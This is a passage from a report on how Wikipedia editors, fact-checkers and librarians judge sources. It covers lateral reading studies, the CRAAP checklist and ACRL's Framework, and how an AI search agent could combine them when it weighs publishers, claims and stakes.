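| Average time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Average score for that answer and its sourcing (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The times make the slower groups look faster than they were, because they leave out people who never got there, such as the nine students and two historians who never left the College's first page.

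Most historians and students tried to judge a site by studying it. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the bottom of the College's article, and several said that citations to real journals made them trust it more. Students mentioned the layout, the logo, the .org address and the absence of advertisements, all of which any organisation can arrange for itself.

The fact-checkers left the College's page almost at once. One spent eight seconds there before he searched for the group's name, opened the Wikipedia article and learned why it had split from the Academy. He returned to the bullying article after 80 seconds and noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out", which he now read as a reference to gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the bullying article alone.

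The fact-checkers were the slowest group on the lawsuit. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a campaign site run by a teachers' union and accepted it without comment. A fact-checker took 50 seconds, nearly 20 of which she spent reading the search results. She skipped the pages belonging to either side, then confirmed the name in both Wikipedia and *The Washington Post*.

The scoring partly explains the fact-checkers' lead on this task. People who correctly named Welch but relied on a partisan site got one point out of four, so the scores measure how well people verified the name as well as whether they found it. The first two tasks also suited people who look up an organisation's background, since each involved a group whose agenda was easy to miss on its own site. The groups of participants were also small and unusual. Wineburg told Stanford News that the sample was "the opposite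 of a random sample".

Still, the fact-checkers' method probably helped, not just their job. Two of the historians also left pages within half a minute, as the fact-checkers did, and both saw through the College's site.

None of the tasks involved judging whether an article's claims were true. A restaurant lobby's sponsorship is a good reason to discount an article about wages, but it isn't evidence of how higher pay affects hamburger prices.

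### Lateral reading as a procedure

Wineburg and McGrew named the habit lateral reading, after the row of tabs that fact-checkers open across the top of a browser. Before studying a page, the reader stops to ask who published it and whether they already know that publisher. If they don't, they leave the page and search for the publisher's name.

The wording of this search matters. One historian searched for minimumwage.com as two words, "minimum wage.com", and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site. Putting the name in quotation marks or adding words such as "funding" or "who is behind" would have helped.

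Next, the reader looks through the search results before opening any, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. The addresses and short extracts indicate who published each page, and the top result may be there because its owner knows how search engines rank pages. Fact-checkers often scanned the whole first page of results, and sometimes the second and third.

Then the reader follows the important claim back towards its origin. A fact-checker investigating the Employment Policies Institute found that SourceWatch, a site that profiles lobbying groups, called the institute a front group. She followed the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story, searched it for the institute's name, and found a *New York Times* reporter's account of visiting the address and seeing no sign of a separate office. This took her a little over two minutes, and she had barely read the original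 article.

The fact-checkers stopped when they could name who was behind a site and had confirmed it with a source they trusted, though the study gives no formal stopping rule. On the minimum wage task, they visited six sites on average. After these checks, a reader can return to the first page, if it still seems worth reading, and will know what to watch for.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, turned these habits into a sequence for students called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotations and media to their original context. An earlier version, which Brodsky and colleagues tested, had four "moves": look for trusted work, find the original, investigate the source, and circle back if stuck. It also told students to check their emotions, because people are more likely to share material that stirs them up. Finding better coverage is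 the most useful addition for someone who only wants an answer, because they can use a good source that covers the same claim and ignore the doubtful page.

### Whether people can learn it

Brodsky and colleagues studied 230 first-year students in a civics course at a large public university. Four instructors each taught Caulfield's moves in some of their classes but not in others, so 136 students were taught the moves and 94 served as controls. The classes that covered the moves spent six sessions on them and had three homework assignments. Before and after those lessons, students in both groups judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasoning, and the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 4.

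Both groups began at about 1.2. Afterwards the taught students averaged 2.22 and the controls 1.15, a gap of roughly 1.5 standard deviations. That is a very large effect for a few hours of teaching, partly because of the scoring. A student could score 3 or 4 only by searching outside the page, so a control student who judged the content correctly by other means got little credit. Among the taught students, 39% never combined an outside search with a correct judgment on any of the four problems. Caulfield was also one of the researchers.

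*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test in an urban school district. High school teachers gave 271 students six one-hour lessons over three months, while another 228 students served as controls. The study randomly assigned whole groups rather than individuals (a cluster-randomised design), and the paper reports that the taught students became significantly better at judging credibility. The test covered more than lateral reading. According to the paper's supplement, one task asked whether an anonymous photograph proved what its caption claimed, and another used the website of a climate group sponsored by fossil fuel companies.

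*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to judge sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, or 0.36 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four approaches compared, at 0.55, but its results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.34 to 1.44.

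Across all four approaches, teaching changed how people searched more than how they judged credibility, with effect sizes of 0.51 and 0.29. An effect of 0.29 would move an average student to about the 61st percentile of an untaught group.

*Measuring what matters* illustrates how students can find the decisive fact about a source without understanding what it means. It analysed answers from one biology teacher's students before and after five lessons, with no control group. The share who tried to read laterally about a climate website rose from 7% to 61%. Some of them found that Exxon Mobil funded the group behind the site and took this as a sign that it was credible.

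The gains may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a randomised study from 2026, tested a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, and another learned to search for specific claims. Both became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some of the effects could have been due to chance. Two weeks later every group had improved, including the controls, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups. Forgetting is less of a worry for a language model because its developer can repeat the instructions at the start of every task.

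### When searching makes people more wrong

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news. The experiments tested the assumption behind advice to "look it up", which is that a search will find something better than the page being checked.

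In the first experiment, 3,006 Americans judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged half the participants to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer. Encouraging people to search raised their chance of rating a false or misleading article as true from roughly 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

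In the second experiment, people judged a false article, searched for information about it, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the same articles three to six months later. The effect was almost the same, and it was similar for articles about COVID-19.

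In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall. The rise was larger among people who got at least a tenth of their results from news sites that the rating service NewsGuard considered unreliable. People who saw only very reliable sites showed no detectable rise. This comparison can't prove that unreliable results caused the false beliefs, because different kinds of people typed different searches and so saw different results.

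Search results depended heavily on the wording of the query. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" alone did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it mostly turns up sites that do. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a data void.

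Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. That is only slightly more than the 5.7-point rise for false articles, so searching did very little to help participants tell the two apart. They probably became more confident largely because other sites seemed to be reporting the same thing, which is weak evidence when the sites copy one another.

These experiments tested a general instruction to search, given to people without much practice. They did not test whether participants investigated the publisher, chose neutral search terms or passed over weak results, as the fact-checkers did. The German study, which did teach people how to search, found no sign that either method backfired. Searching also helped in a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where 104 participants gave misleading videos an average credibility score of 2.2 before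 searching and 1.9 afterwards. So searching can help or harm, most likely depending on the quality of the results.

### What stops the regress

Lateral reading replaces trust in one page with trust in others. A reader who doubts the College's website and consults Wikipedia still needs a reason to believe Wikipedia. On a worksheet, Wineburg and colleagues asked students about the outside sources they had used: "How do you know that these are trustworthy sources?" A student could answer by investigating those sources, then the sources about them, and so on without end.

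The fact-checkers avoided this problem because they already knew a lot about sources. Wineburg and McGrew say this knowledge included where various sites stood politically and which signs of reliability were easy to fake. Students get their starting knowledge from teachers. *Addressing Unhelpful/Checklist Strategies*, a set of training slides for teachers, recommends Wikipedia, news stories and fact-checking organisations, and suggests custom search engines as one form of support. It also warns that "not all lateral sources are created equal".

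A starting set of sources doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as the sources have different biases. The fact-checker who looked up the College found critical reports from civil liberties groups that opposed it. One of the historians found a headline on Breitbart, a right-wing site, in which the College called a court ruling for same-sex marriage a tragic day for children. The critics and the sympathetic site agreed on what the College stood for, and a shared bias is unlikely to explain that agreement.

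It also helps if the search leads to evidence that doesn't depend on reputation. In one lesson, students investigate Joseph Mercola, a doctor who sells dietary supplements online. His Wikipedia article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration warned him and his company in 2005, 2006 and 2011 about illegal claims for their products. A reader can look for the original warnings. Court records, company accounts and forecasts that can now be checked against events can also provide this kind of evidence.

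The method fails when a search can't reach independent critics. Suppose that critical coverage turns up for 80% of bad publishers and 10% of good ones, and that a reader starts with even odds that a site is bad. Finding criticism raises that probability to 89%, and finding none lowers it to 18%. But if the site and its allies fill the results, so that criticism turns up for only 10% of bad publishers too, finding none leaves the probability at 50%, though the reader may feel reassured. A reader who treats a lack of coverage as a bad sign will also unfairly reject small local newspapers and new research groups that nobody has written about.

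The sources that fact-checkers already trust can also all be wrong together, because they depend on one another. Fact-checkers consult Wikipedia, Wikipedia's editors rely on newspapers, and newspapers employ fact-checkers. When all three repeat the same early mistake, a fact-checker who uses lateral reading to check one against the others will find that they agree.

### The fact-checkers' own standard

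Fact-checking organisations are usually among the first sources treated as reliable, so someone has to vouch for them too. The International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation in Florida, has had a code of principles since 2016. Signatories promise to be non-partisan, to be open about their sources, funding and methods, and to correct mistakes openly. Outside assessors review an organisation's work before the network accepts it as a signatory.

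Under the code's detailed criteria, as revised in 2020, fact-checkers should prefer primary sources where suitable ones exist, while Wikipedia's editors usually prefer secondary ones. The code's approach suits an AI system. Fact-checkers must also use more than one named source for the key parts of a claim, unless only one relevant source exists, and disclose any interests that might affect what a source says. An organisation can follow all of these procedures and still reach a wrong verdict.

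Fact-checkers' verdicts can be tested by seeing whether those who work separately agree. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Sian Lee and colleagues, 2023) found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. Only one pair of verdicts conflicted after the study allowed for small differences between the two rating scales. Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true".

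Agreement is also lower when fact-checkers don't choose what to check. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues gave three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, and all three chose the same category for only about half of the articles. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that can be settled, so high agreement among published fact-checks is weak evidence that they would agree on harder cases. An AI system can reasonably treat a verdict of "false" from two fact-checkers as strong evidence if they worked separately. It should read the reasoning behind a "half true" verdict before relying on it.

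### What an AI agent could do and log

An AI agent can do every step of lateral reading with an ordinary search tool, and TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations, has based tests on the method. The fact-checker who exposed the Employment Policies Institute needed one search and five pages beyond the original article. The estimates below are rough and apply to checking one page from an unfamiliar publisher.

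| Step | What the agent could log | Extra searches |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and identify the publisher | The publisher's name, and whether the agent already has a dated assessment of it | 0 |
| Find out who is behind it | The query, the outside pages opened, and the owner, funder and interests found | 1 to 2 |
| Scan the results before opening any | The results on offer, those it skipped and why | 0 |
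| Look for better coverage of the claim | The query, and which outlets reported the claim separately | 1 to 2 |
| Trace the claim to its origin | The chain of links, and where it ended or broke | 0 to 3 |
| Return to the page, or drop it | The decision and the fact that settled it | 0 |

A full check takes between two and seven searches per page. Claude typically makes one to three searches to answer a simple factual question, so checking a single source could easily take more searches than answering the question. A report that cites ten unfamiliar publishers would need 20 to 70 extra searches.

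An agent can avoid many of these searches by checking only the sources its conclusion depends on. It can also store and reuse what it learns about a publisher, which removes the second step and leaves one to five searches per page. Each stored assessment needs a subject and a date, since a publisher can change hands, as CNET did. The agent still has to check the claim itself each time.

Software can easily prevent some of the mistakes in these studies. The agent can exclude a publisher's own website when it searches for information about that publisher, which would have helped the historian who kept finding minimumwage.com. It can also put a claim into neutral words before searching, instead of pasting in the headline. However, excluding one website won't remove the websites of the publisher's allies, and a neutral query can still return copies of the same story.

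The log should come from the search tool's records, not the model's description of what it did. Before the fact-checking lessons in the civics course, the students said they checked sources in these ways between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% combined an outside search with a correct judgment on even one problem. A record of queries and pages would show whether an agent had looked beyond the original site. The log should also include the agent's reason for trusting or rejecting the source, because a list of pages would not show that an agent had found Exxon Mobil's funding and counted it in the group's favour.

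## How librarians teach people to judge sources

For decades, librarians have taught students to judge a source by asking a fixed list of questions about it. Many libraries now also teach lateral reading, often as SIFT, but the lists remain common. ACRL, the academic librarians' association, has taken a different approach since 2016, when its Framework for Information Literacy replaced a set of measurable skills with six broad ideas about how experts treat information.

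### The CRAAP test

Sarah Blakeslee, a librarian at California State University, Chico, created the best-known list of criteria in 2004. Librarians already taught most of them, but she had trouble remembering them. After rejecting abbreviations such as AAOCC and COACA, she changed a few of the words and arrived at CRAAP. *Evaluating Information* (2010), a handout on the test from the university's Meriam Library, has 25 questions under the five letters.

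| Criterion | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Currency | When did the information appear? Does the topic need recent information? Do the links work? |
| Relevance | Does it answer your question? Who is the intended audience? Would you be comfortable citing it? |
| Authority | Who is the author, publisher or sponsor? What are their credentials? Is there contact information? Does the web address reveal anything? |
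| Accuracy | Does evidence support it? Has anyone reviewed it? Can you verify it elsewhere? Are there spelling mistakes? |
| Purpose | Does it aim to inform, teach, sell, entertain or persuade? Is it fact, opinion or propaganda? |

The criteria are older than the web. Mike Caulfield, who devised SIFT, traces their history in *A Short History of CRAAP* (2018), a post on his blog, Hapgood. Librarians first used such criteria to decide what to buy on a limited budget. At a series of meetings in 1978, for example, health professionals discussed eight criteria for choosing printed health materials, including accuracy, currency and point of view. In the 1990s librarians applied similar criteria to websites, then taught them to students.

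The move to the web made sources harder to judge. *Have a CCOW* (Tardiff, 2022) recounts Marc Meola's 2004 objection that printed works name their author and publisher in standard places, while websites often don't. Tardiff suspects that the relevance criterion is also left over from purchasing, when librarians had to ask whether a book suited their collection. Relevance helps a reader decide whether a page is useful, but a relevant page can still be wrong.

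### Why the checklist often fails

Caulfield tries the test on an article that accuses Julia Ioffe, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, of serious errors. The article passes easily because it is recent, relevant and well written, cites plenty of sources, and appears to be meant as a fact-check. But it comes from FakeCheck, a unit of the Russian broadcaster RT, and once readers know that, the other answers are of little use to them.

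A website can do well on about ten of the handout's 25 questions even if nothing it publishes is true. Its owner needs to supply a recent date, working links, a named author with credentials, contact details, a suitable web address, a calm tone, correct spelling and a clear statement of purpose. Only two of the questions mention other sources.

Web addresses are an especially poor clue to reliability. *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* (Ziv and Bene, 2022) reports that 49% of hate groups have a .org address. It also describes a test in which 3,446 American high school students judged a website that denies human-caused climate change; 96% failed to discover the site's ties to the fossil fuel industry, and some gave its .org address as a reason to trust it. Libraries still disagree about whether to consider address endings. A checklist from the University of Toronto Scarborough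 includes a box to tick if the address ends in .edu or .gov, while *Evaluating for Credibility*, a chapter in a library textbook from Ohio State University, lists address endings among the things to ignore.

The CRAAP test also has no rule for combining the answers to its questions. If each question were worth one point, a polished page that failed only the question about propaganda would score 96%, higher than a genuine court record from 1990 with no contact details and several typing errors.

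There is some evidence that the criteria add little to what students already do. In 1998 Ann Scholz-Crane asked students to evaluate two flawed websites, and gave a list of criteria to only one group. By Caulfield's account, the other group used the same criteria anyway. Only 7 of 25 students noticed that an organisation had produced the press release on its own website. None showed any sign of having looked beyond the original document to identify an author, whereas all four librarians who did the task had looked elsewhere.

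Ziv and Bene examined the advice that 50 leading American colleges and universities gave students in 2019 and 2020. They found checklists at 48 of them. More than half of the 50 also recommended checking other websites, but didn't say when to do that and when to use the checklist. Ziv and Bene found no study in which teaching a checklist had improved students' judgements online, although several studies of lateral reading had found improvements. They recommend looking outside the page first and reading it closely only if it seems worth the time.

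Defenders of the test reply that the problem is how people use it. According to the handout, the importance of each criterion depends on the reader's situation. Manchester Metropolitan University gives its students the same advice and adds that a source may fail the test and still be useful. Tardiff argues that the criteria don't require readers to stay on the page, and that poor results may come from the teaching, since a librarian often gets only one 50-minute class. Chico State, the test's own university, also encourages readers to look further. Its *CRAAP Test Separates Good Resources from Bad*, which applies the test to claims about COVID-19, advises readers to check authority by finding other sources that confirm or dispute the claim.

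This defence is fair to the criteria, but it makes the test depend on knowing which questions matter for a given page. That is much of the work of evaluating a page, and beginners lack the judgement to do it. Tardiff tries to help with a replacement that turns questions into actions, such as searching for the author's name and gathering several experts' views. It drops relevance, and it no longer treats currency as a main criterion because how much a source's age matters depends on the topic.

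A common complaint about the CRAAP test is that students find its 25 questions overwhelming, but this hardly applies to a language model, which can answer them all in seconds. The other two objections do apply to AI. A model that reads only the page can be misled by the same faked cues as a student, and a program that grades sources needs an explicit rule for combining the answers, which CRAAP lacks.

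### The six frames

ACRL's Framework sets out six frames rather than a test for sources. Each frame consists of a central concept, "knowledge practices" that learners can carry out, and "dispositions", or attitudes, that they should develop.

The frame "Authority Is Constructed and Contextual" deals most directly with whom to believe. "Information Creation as a Process" is about how the production of information, including whether anyone edits it, affects what it is good for. "Information Has Value" covers the money, laws and power that influence what people publish and who can read it. "Research as Inquiry" describes research as a series of questions in which each answer raises new ones. "Scholarship as Conversation" is about how scholars respond to one another over time, so one work rarely settles a question. "Searching as Strategic Exploration" is about students changing their approach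 as they learn what is available.

In the 2015 wording of its authority frame, ACRL describes authority as "a type of influence recognized or exerted within a community". ACRL calls it constructed because "various communities may recognize different types of authority" and contextual because "the information need may help to determine the level of authority required".

ACRL's one-page summary *Authority Is Constructed and Contextual* lists three types of authority: subject expertise, position in society and special experience. The best source depends on the question. When a river floods a town, for example, a hydrologist can explain why the water rose, the mayor can say whether an evacuation order is in force, and a resident can say when the water reached her street.

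How authoritative a source needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. One fairly reliable source may be enough for someone checking how long a film is, but not for someone checking whether two medicines are safe to take together.

### Is authority only social agreement?

The flood example fits a modest reading of the frame, in which the question determines whose expertise counts. The word "constructed" can also be read more radically, to mean that authority is only social agreement. If social agreement were the only basis for judging sources, a community that trusted astrologers would have authorities as good as any other community's.

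Critics fear that the frame leads to the radical reading. In 2017 Nathan Rinne asked in the title of an article whether the Framework was a "truth-less construction" waiting to be scrapped. In *ACCentuating Epistemology in the ACC Frame*, Campbell Rice and Helregel summarise the worry that if social processes create authority, then perhaps all authorities are equal, and any claim can be true in some context.

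Campbell Rice and Helregel reply that people using the frame are also supposed to seek accuracy and determine whether the information from different authorities is valid. Those instructions would make little sense if every authority were equally good. The two writers compare the frame's ideal reader to someone at the last of three stages that psychologists describe in how people think about knowledge. People often begin by thinking every question has one certain answer, and may then decide that everything is a matter of opinion. At the last stage, they accept that knowledge is uncertain but still think evidence and argument make some positions better than others.

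Even so, Campbell Rice and Helregel want the wording to include a practice of making careful judgements about claims, partly to answer the charge of relativism. Other critics had the opposite complaint, that the Framework didn't go far enough. Battista and colleagues (2015), in *Seeking Social Justice in the ACRL Framework*, agreed that authority reflects unequal power and wanted the Framework to connect information literacy explicitly to social justice. Their point matters for accuracy too, because a community that grants authority by status will overlook some people who are right.

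Separating authority from reliability resolves much of the disagreement. The Framework defines authority as a kind of influence, and communities do decide who has influence, but not who is right. The Ohio State textbook gives the example of two Australian researchers who in 1979 identified a bacterium as the cause of most stomach ulcers. They struggled for years to convince other doctors, who blamed stress, and didn't receive a Nobel Prize until 2005. In the meantime, most of the recognised authorities were mistaken, which couldn't happen if being right only meant having the agreement of one's profession. Most people who contradict a whole profession are wrong, though, so the case doesn't justify favouring outsiders in general.

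The frame is defensible on the modest reading, but it teaches readers that communities have different criteria for authority without giving them a way to tell which criteria lead to true beliefs. ACRL's companion documents for particular fields help a little. The one for science and engineering emphasises reproducible research, while the one for journalism also accepts lived experience. Each suits some questions, but if parents' experience and controlled studies conflict on whether a vaccine causes autism, an AI system needs a reason to prefer the studies. They are better evidence because they compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children, which no parent's experience can do.

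### Revisions and advice about AI

ACRL's board approved a revised Framework on 2 September 2026. *Revised Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (Free, 2026) reports that the task force had reviewed more than 200 articles, conducted a survey and held five focus groups. The new version has more on emerging technologies and critical approaches to information literacy.

The task force's leaders described their plans for AI earlier in the year in *The Framework's Next Chapter*, an interview by Miller, Ross and Maye. They were adding references to AI and examples involving it to the existing frames, because they thought the underlying concepts still applied. They said they might add a new frame if AI changed enough to need one.

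In October 2025, the ACRL board also approved a set of AI competencies for academic library workers (Edwards, 2025, *ACRL Board of Directors Approves New AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers*). The competencies are a basis for training staff, so they are of limited use to a developer deciding which pages a model should cite.

Brandeis University's *Generative AI and Critical Evaluation*, written in 2023, tells students to break an AI-generated answer into separate claims and search for each one. It replaces the question "Who's behind this information?" with "Who can confirm this information?", because chatbots at the time didn't reliably identify their sources. Systems that search the web now link to the pages they read, so a user can ask both questions. The advice to check each claim is still good, since a real link can lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

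*Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts* (Laflen, 2026) shows how little close reading can reveal. Laflen asked Google's Gemini to write a paper arguing that buildings should not have stairs, and to use real sources. The result had a clear thesis, a tidy structure and three references to well-known organisations. Only one of the references existed as written, and it didn't argue for eliminating stairs. Newer models invent fewer references, but people can use them to give any web page the same polish with almost no effort. An AI system that searches the web will find many such pages, which is another reason for it to give little weight to good spelling, a professional tone or a long bibliography.

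### Turning two frames into a score

The Framework's most useful idea for an AI developer is that the standard a source must meet depends on the information need. Before judging any source, a system can work out what kind of expertise the question calls for and how certain the answer has to be. The Framework was not intended as a scoring scheme, and a passage that Cal Poly Pomona reproduces distinguishes it from "a set of standards or learning outcomes" and from any prescribed list of skills.

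The Ohio State textbook applies the first half of this idea well. A doctorate in chemistry does not qualify someone in criminology, and someone who has lived in a rural county for years may be as credible about life there as a professor of rural sociology. But the textbook also asks students to grade each source from A to E and suggests that they may use anything graded C or better. A fixed pass mark ignores how serious a mistake would be, so a source graded C would be acceptable for both a film's length and a drug's safety.

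Some of the practices in the authority and searching frames leave evidence that a grader could check. The table applies these practices to an agent researching whether a herbal syrup shortens colds.

| Frame | Behaviour to score | What would earn the point |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | States the expertise and strength of evidence needed before searching | Asks for clinical trials, preferably more than one |
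| Authority | Bases each main claim on a source with that expertise | Uses customer reviews for the taste, but not for recovery time |
| Authority | Reports disagreement between qualified sources | Mentions a good trial that found no benefit |
| Searching | Chooses a search tool that suits the need | Searches a medical database as well as the general web |
| Searching | Changes the query when the results are poor | Gets a page of online shops, then searches for trials of the main ingredient |

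These points reward good habits, but they leave out much of the Framework's purpose. Leslie Ross, who helped lead the revision, observes that a student can mimic a skill without understanding the concept behind it. An agent can do the same by writing a sensible statement about expertise and then citing the first page it finds. Scoring the first two behaviours together would catch that. Attitudes such as open-mindedness are harder to score, because a model can easily write that it has considered other views. A grader would have to change the evidence and see whether the model's conclusion changed too.

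The score also depends on whether the grader knows which expertise the question needs, which is the judgement the authority frame is meant to teach. Under the frame, learners should recognise authority in unexpected places, but a grader with a list of approved experts would penalise an agent for doing so. In the early 1980s, a grader who insisted on the leading ulcer specialists would have marked down an agent that cited the two Australians.

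## Writing one set of criteria from the three standards

A developer can't just combine the three professions' rules, because some of the rules conflict. For example, Wikipedia editors usually prefer secondary sources, while fact-checkers prefer primary ones. The professions also differ in what they judge and how they discover their mistakes.

| | Wikipedia editors | Fact-checkers | Librarians |
|---|---|---|---|
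| What they judge | Whether a source can back a given statement; their list rates whole outlets, sometimes by subject or period | Who is behind an unfamiliar page, and where its claim began | Whether a source suits one person's question |
| Evidence they use | Corrections, editorial review, past errors, and use by publications they already trust | Other sites' reports on the owner, funder and interests, plus original documents | Answers to a checklist, mostly from the page itself; under ACRL's Framework, the expertise the question needs |
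| Who decides | Volunteers, in public discussion | One professional | A student, after some teaching |
| Cost | Almost nothing for a listed source, but up to months of debate for a disputed one | A few minutes, or two to seven searches for an AI agent | Minutes for a checklist, years for good judgement |
| How they correct errors | Editors reopen the discussion, though old ratings can stand for years | They publish corrections, and outside assessors review organisations that sign their code | Teachers give feedback, but rarely after the course ends |
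| What they miss | Sources nobody has discussed, and truths no reliable source has published | Publishers nobody independent has covered, and mistakes their trusted sources share | Faked signs of quality, and how to weigh one answer against another |

The three standards conflict less if an agent uses them at different stages. Before searching, it can decide what kind of evidence the question needs, as the librarians' Framework suggests. It can then look up each publisher in a list like Wikipedia's. If the list has no entry, it can investigate the publisher as a fact-checker would.

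### Rate the publisher or the page

Rating publishers takes little work, since one assessment covers thousands of pages, and a publisher can't easily fake a record that other people keep. But a single rating doesn't reflect differences between pages. A good newspaper's website may carry investigations, opinion columns, lightly edited press releases and paid advertisements. Rating each page separately would account for these differences, but the page's owner controls most of what a grader sees there.

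A sensible compromise is to start from the publisher's record on the subject and lower the rating more readily than raise it. Publishers have little reason to fake a "sponsored content" label or an admission that the author holds shares in the company discussed, so an agent can accept these without checking. It should credit favorable signs, such as an author's professorship, only after confirming them in another source.

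### Look sources up or investigate them

A fixed list gives the same result every time, outsiders can inspect it, and nobody can change it by filling the search results with favorable pages. But lists go out of date and cover few publishers. Investigating a publisher works whenever others have written about it, though it takes more effort than checking a list and can fail in a data void, where searches return little reliable information.

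The agent should therefore check the list first and save its searches for unlisted publishers that matter to the answer. Suppose a report cites 30 publishers, the list covers 12, and the conclusions depend on only five of the other 18. Investigating those five would take 10 to 35 searches, compared with 60 to 210 for all 30. The agent should also investigate a listed publisher if its entry is old, its owner has changed, or the entry doesn't cover the subject of the question.

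### Set one threshold or raise it with the stakes

Suppose that stating a claim plainly does a user an amount of good B if the claim is true and an amount of harm H if it is false, and that saying nothing does neither. If p is the probability that the claim is true, stating it does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (B + H).

A right answer about a film's length might do about as much good as a wrong one would do harm, which gives a threshold of 50%. If a wrong answer about combining two medicines would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold is 99%. For a reader who starts at 30%, one source with a likelihood ratio of nine is enough to pass the 50% threshold, but passing the 99% threshold takes three independent sources with that ratio, which raise the probability to 99.7%.

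The case for a single threshold is that it's easier to apply and audit. A system also often doesn't know the stakes, since someone who asks about a lethal dose may be writing a novel or worrying about a child who has swallowed pills. And the formula treats not answering as harmless, but it isn't for someone who has to act tonight with or without an answer.

These are good reasons not to withhold information, but they don't justify stating weakly supported claims with confidence. A better design lets the stakes determine how firmly the system words a claim. If the system has only one source on the two medicines, it can tell the user what that source reports and add that it found no confirmation.

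### Exclude weak sources or attribute claims to them

Attributing a claim to its source keeps information that excluding the claim would lose. "The maker says its syrup shortens colds" is accurate even if the syrup does nothing. Attribution also lets users hear from the occasional outsider who turns out to be right. The case for exclusion is that users may skim past the attribution and remember only the claim.

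Models can have a similar problem. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, with an invented source for each version. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's version appeared twice under the same username, all 13 favoured it over the government's. When two different usernames appeared above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's version. They were evidently responding to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

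The models in this experiment were not the most capable available, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Still, the result suggests that labelling a source as weak may not be enough if the model reads its claim several times. Software should merge copies before the model sees them. After that, a weak source can count as evidence of what its author said, but as little or no evidence that the claim is true. Outlets that deliberately deceive are worth excluding, except when the question is about them.

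The wording of an attribution matters too, because users learn almost nothing from "reports suggest" but have a reason for caution when they read "the company that sells the drug says".

### Decide what to do when no good source exists

If an AI system refuses to answer when it finds no good source, it avoids making a mistake, but the user may then find the same weak pages without any warning about their quality. If it always gives the best answer available, some of its answers will have almost no evidence to support them.

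The most useful reply describes what the system looked for, what the best of the weak sources claims and what evidence would settle the question. It should also distinguish "nobody has tested this" from "tests found no effect", because users can easily confuse the two.

A drafter can't assume models will do this unprompted. Schuster's team also showed the models two equally plausible versions of a fact, with no source for either, and included the correct answer, "Can't be answered", among the options. Only one of the 13 models gave that answer an average probability above 50%, and seven gave it less than 3%.

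### Four pages and two questions

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, makes a migraine drug. A user asks what Larkfield has announced about the drug, and whether it works. A search returns four pages:

- **A press release.** On 3 March, Larkfield announces that patients' migraine days fell by half in a new trial and that it will apply for approval in the autumn.
- **A preprint.** Researchers funded by Larkfield report the same trial, which had 120 patients. Monthly migraine days fell from 8 to 4 on the drug and from 8 to 5 on a placebo. The drug's advantage was one day, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 2.2.
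- **A systematic review.** The previous year, independent researchers combined six earlier trials of the drug, with 1,920 patients in total. Its advantage over a placebo was half a day a month, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **A newspaper report.** On 4 March, under the headline "New pill halves migraines", a reporter repeats the announcement and links to the preprint.

The table scores each page from 0 to 3. A 3 means the system can base its answer on the page, a 2 means the page gives useful support, a 1 means the system should use the page only with attribution, and a 0 means the system should not use the page. None of the professions scores pages this way, so the scores are an interpretation of their rules.

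| Question | Standard | Press release | Preprint | Review | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did Larkfield announce? | Wikipedia editors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| | Fact-checkers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | CRAAP checklist | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Does the drug work? | Wikipedia editors | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Fact-checkers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | CRAAP checklist | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On the first question, Wikipedia editors would accept the press release as a source for what Larkfield said, but would usually prefer the newspaper because it is independent. Independence adds little here, because the press release is the announcement itself, whereas a journalist can shorten or garble it. The newspaper becomes more valuable if Larkfield later edits or deletes the release.

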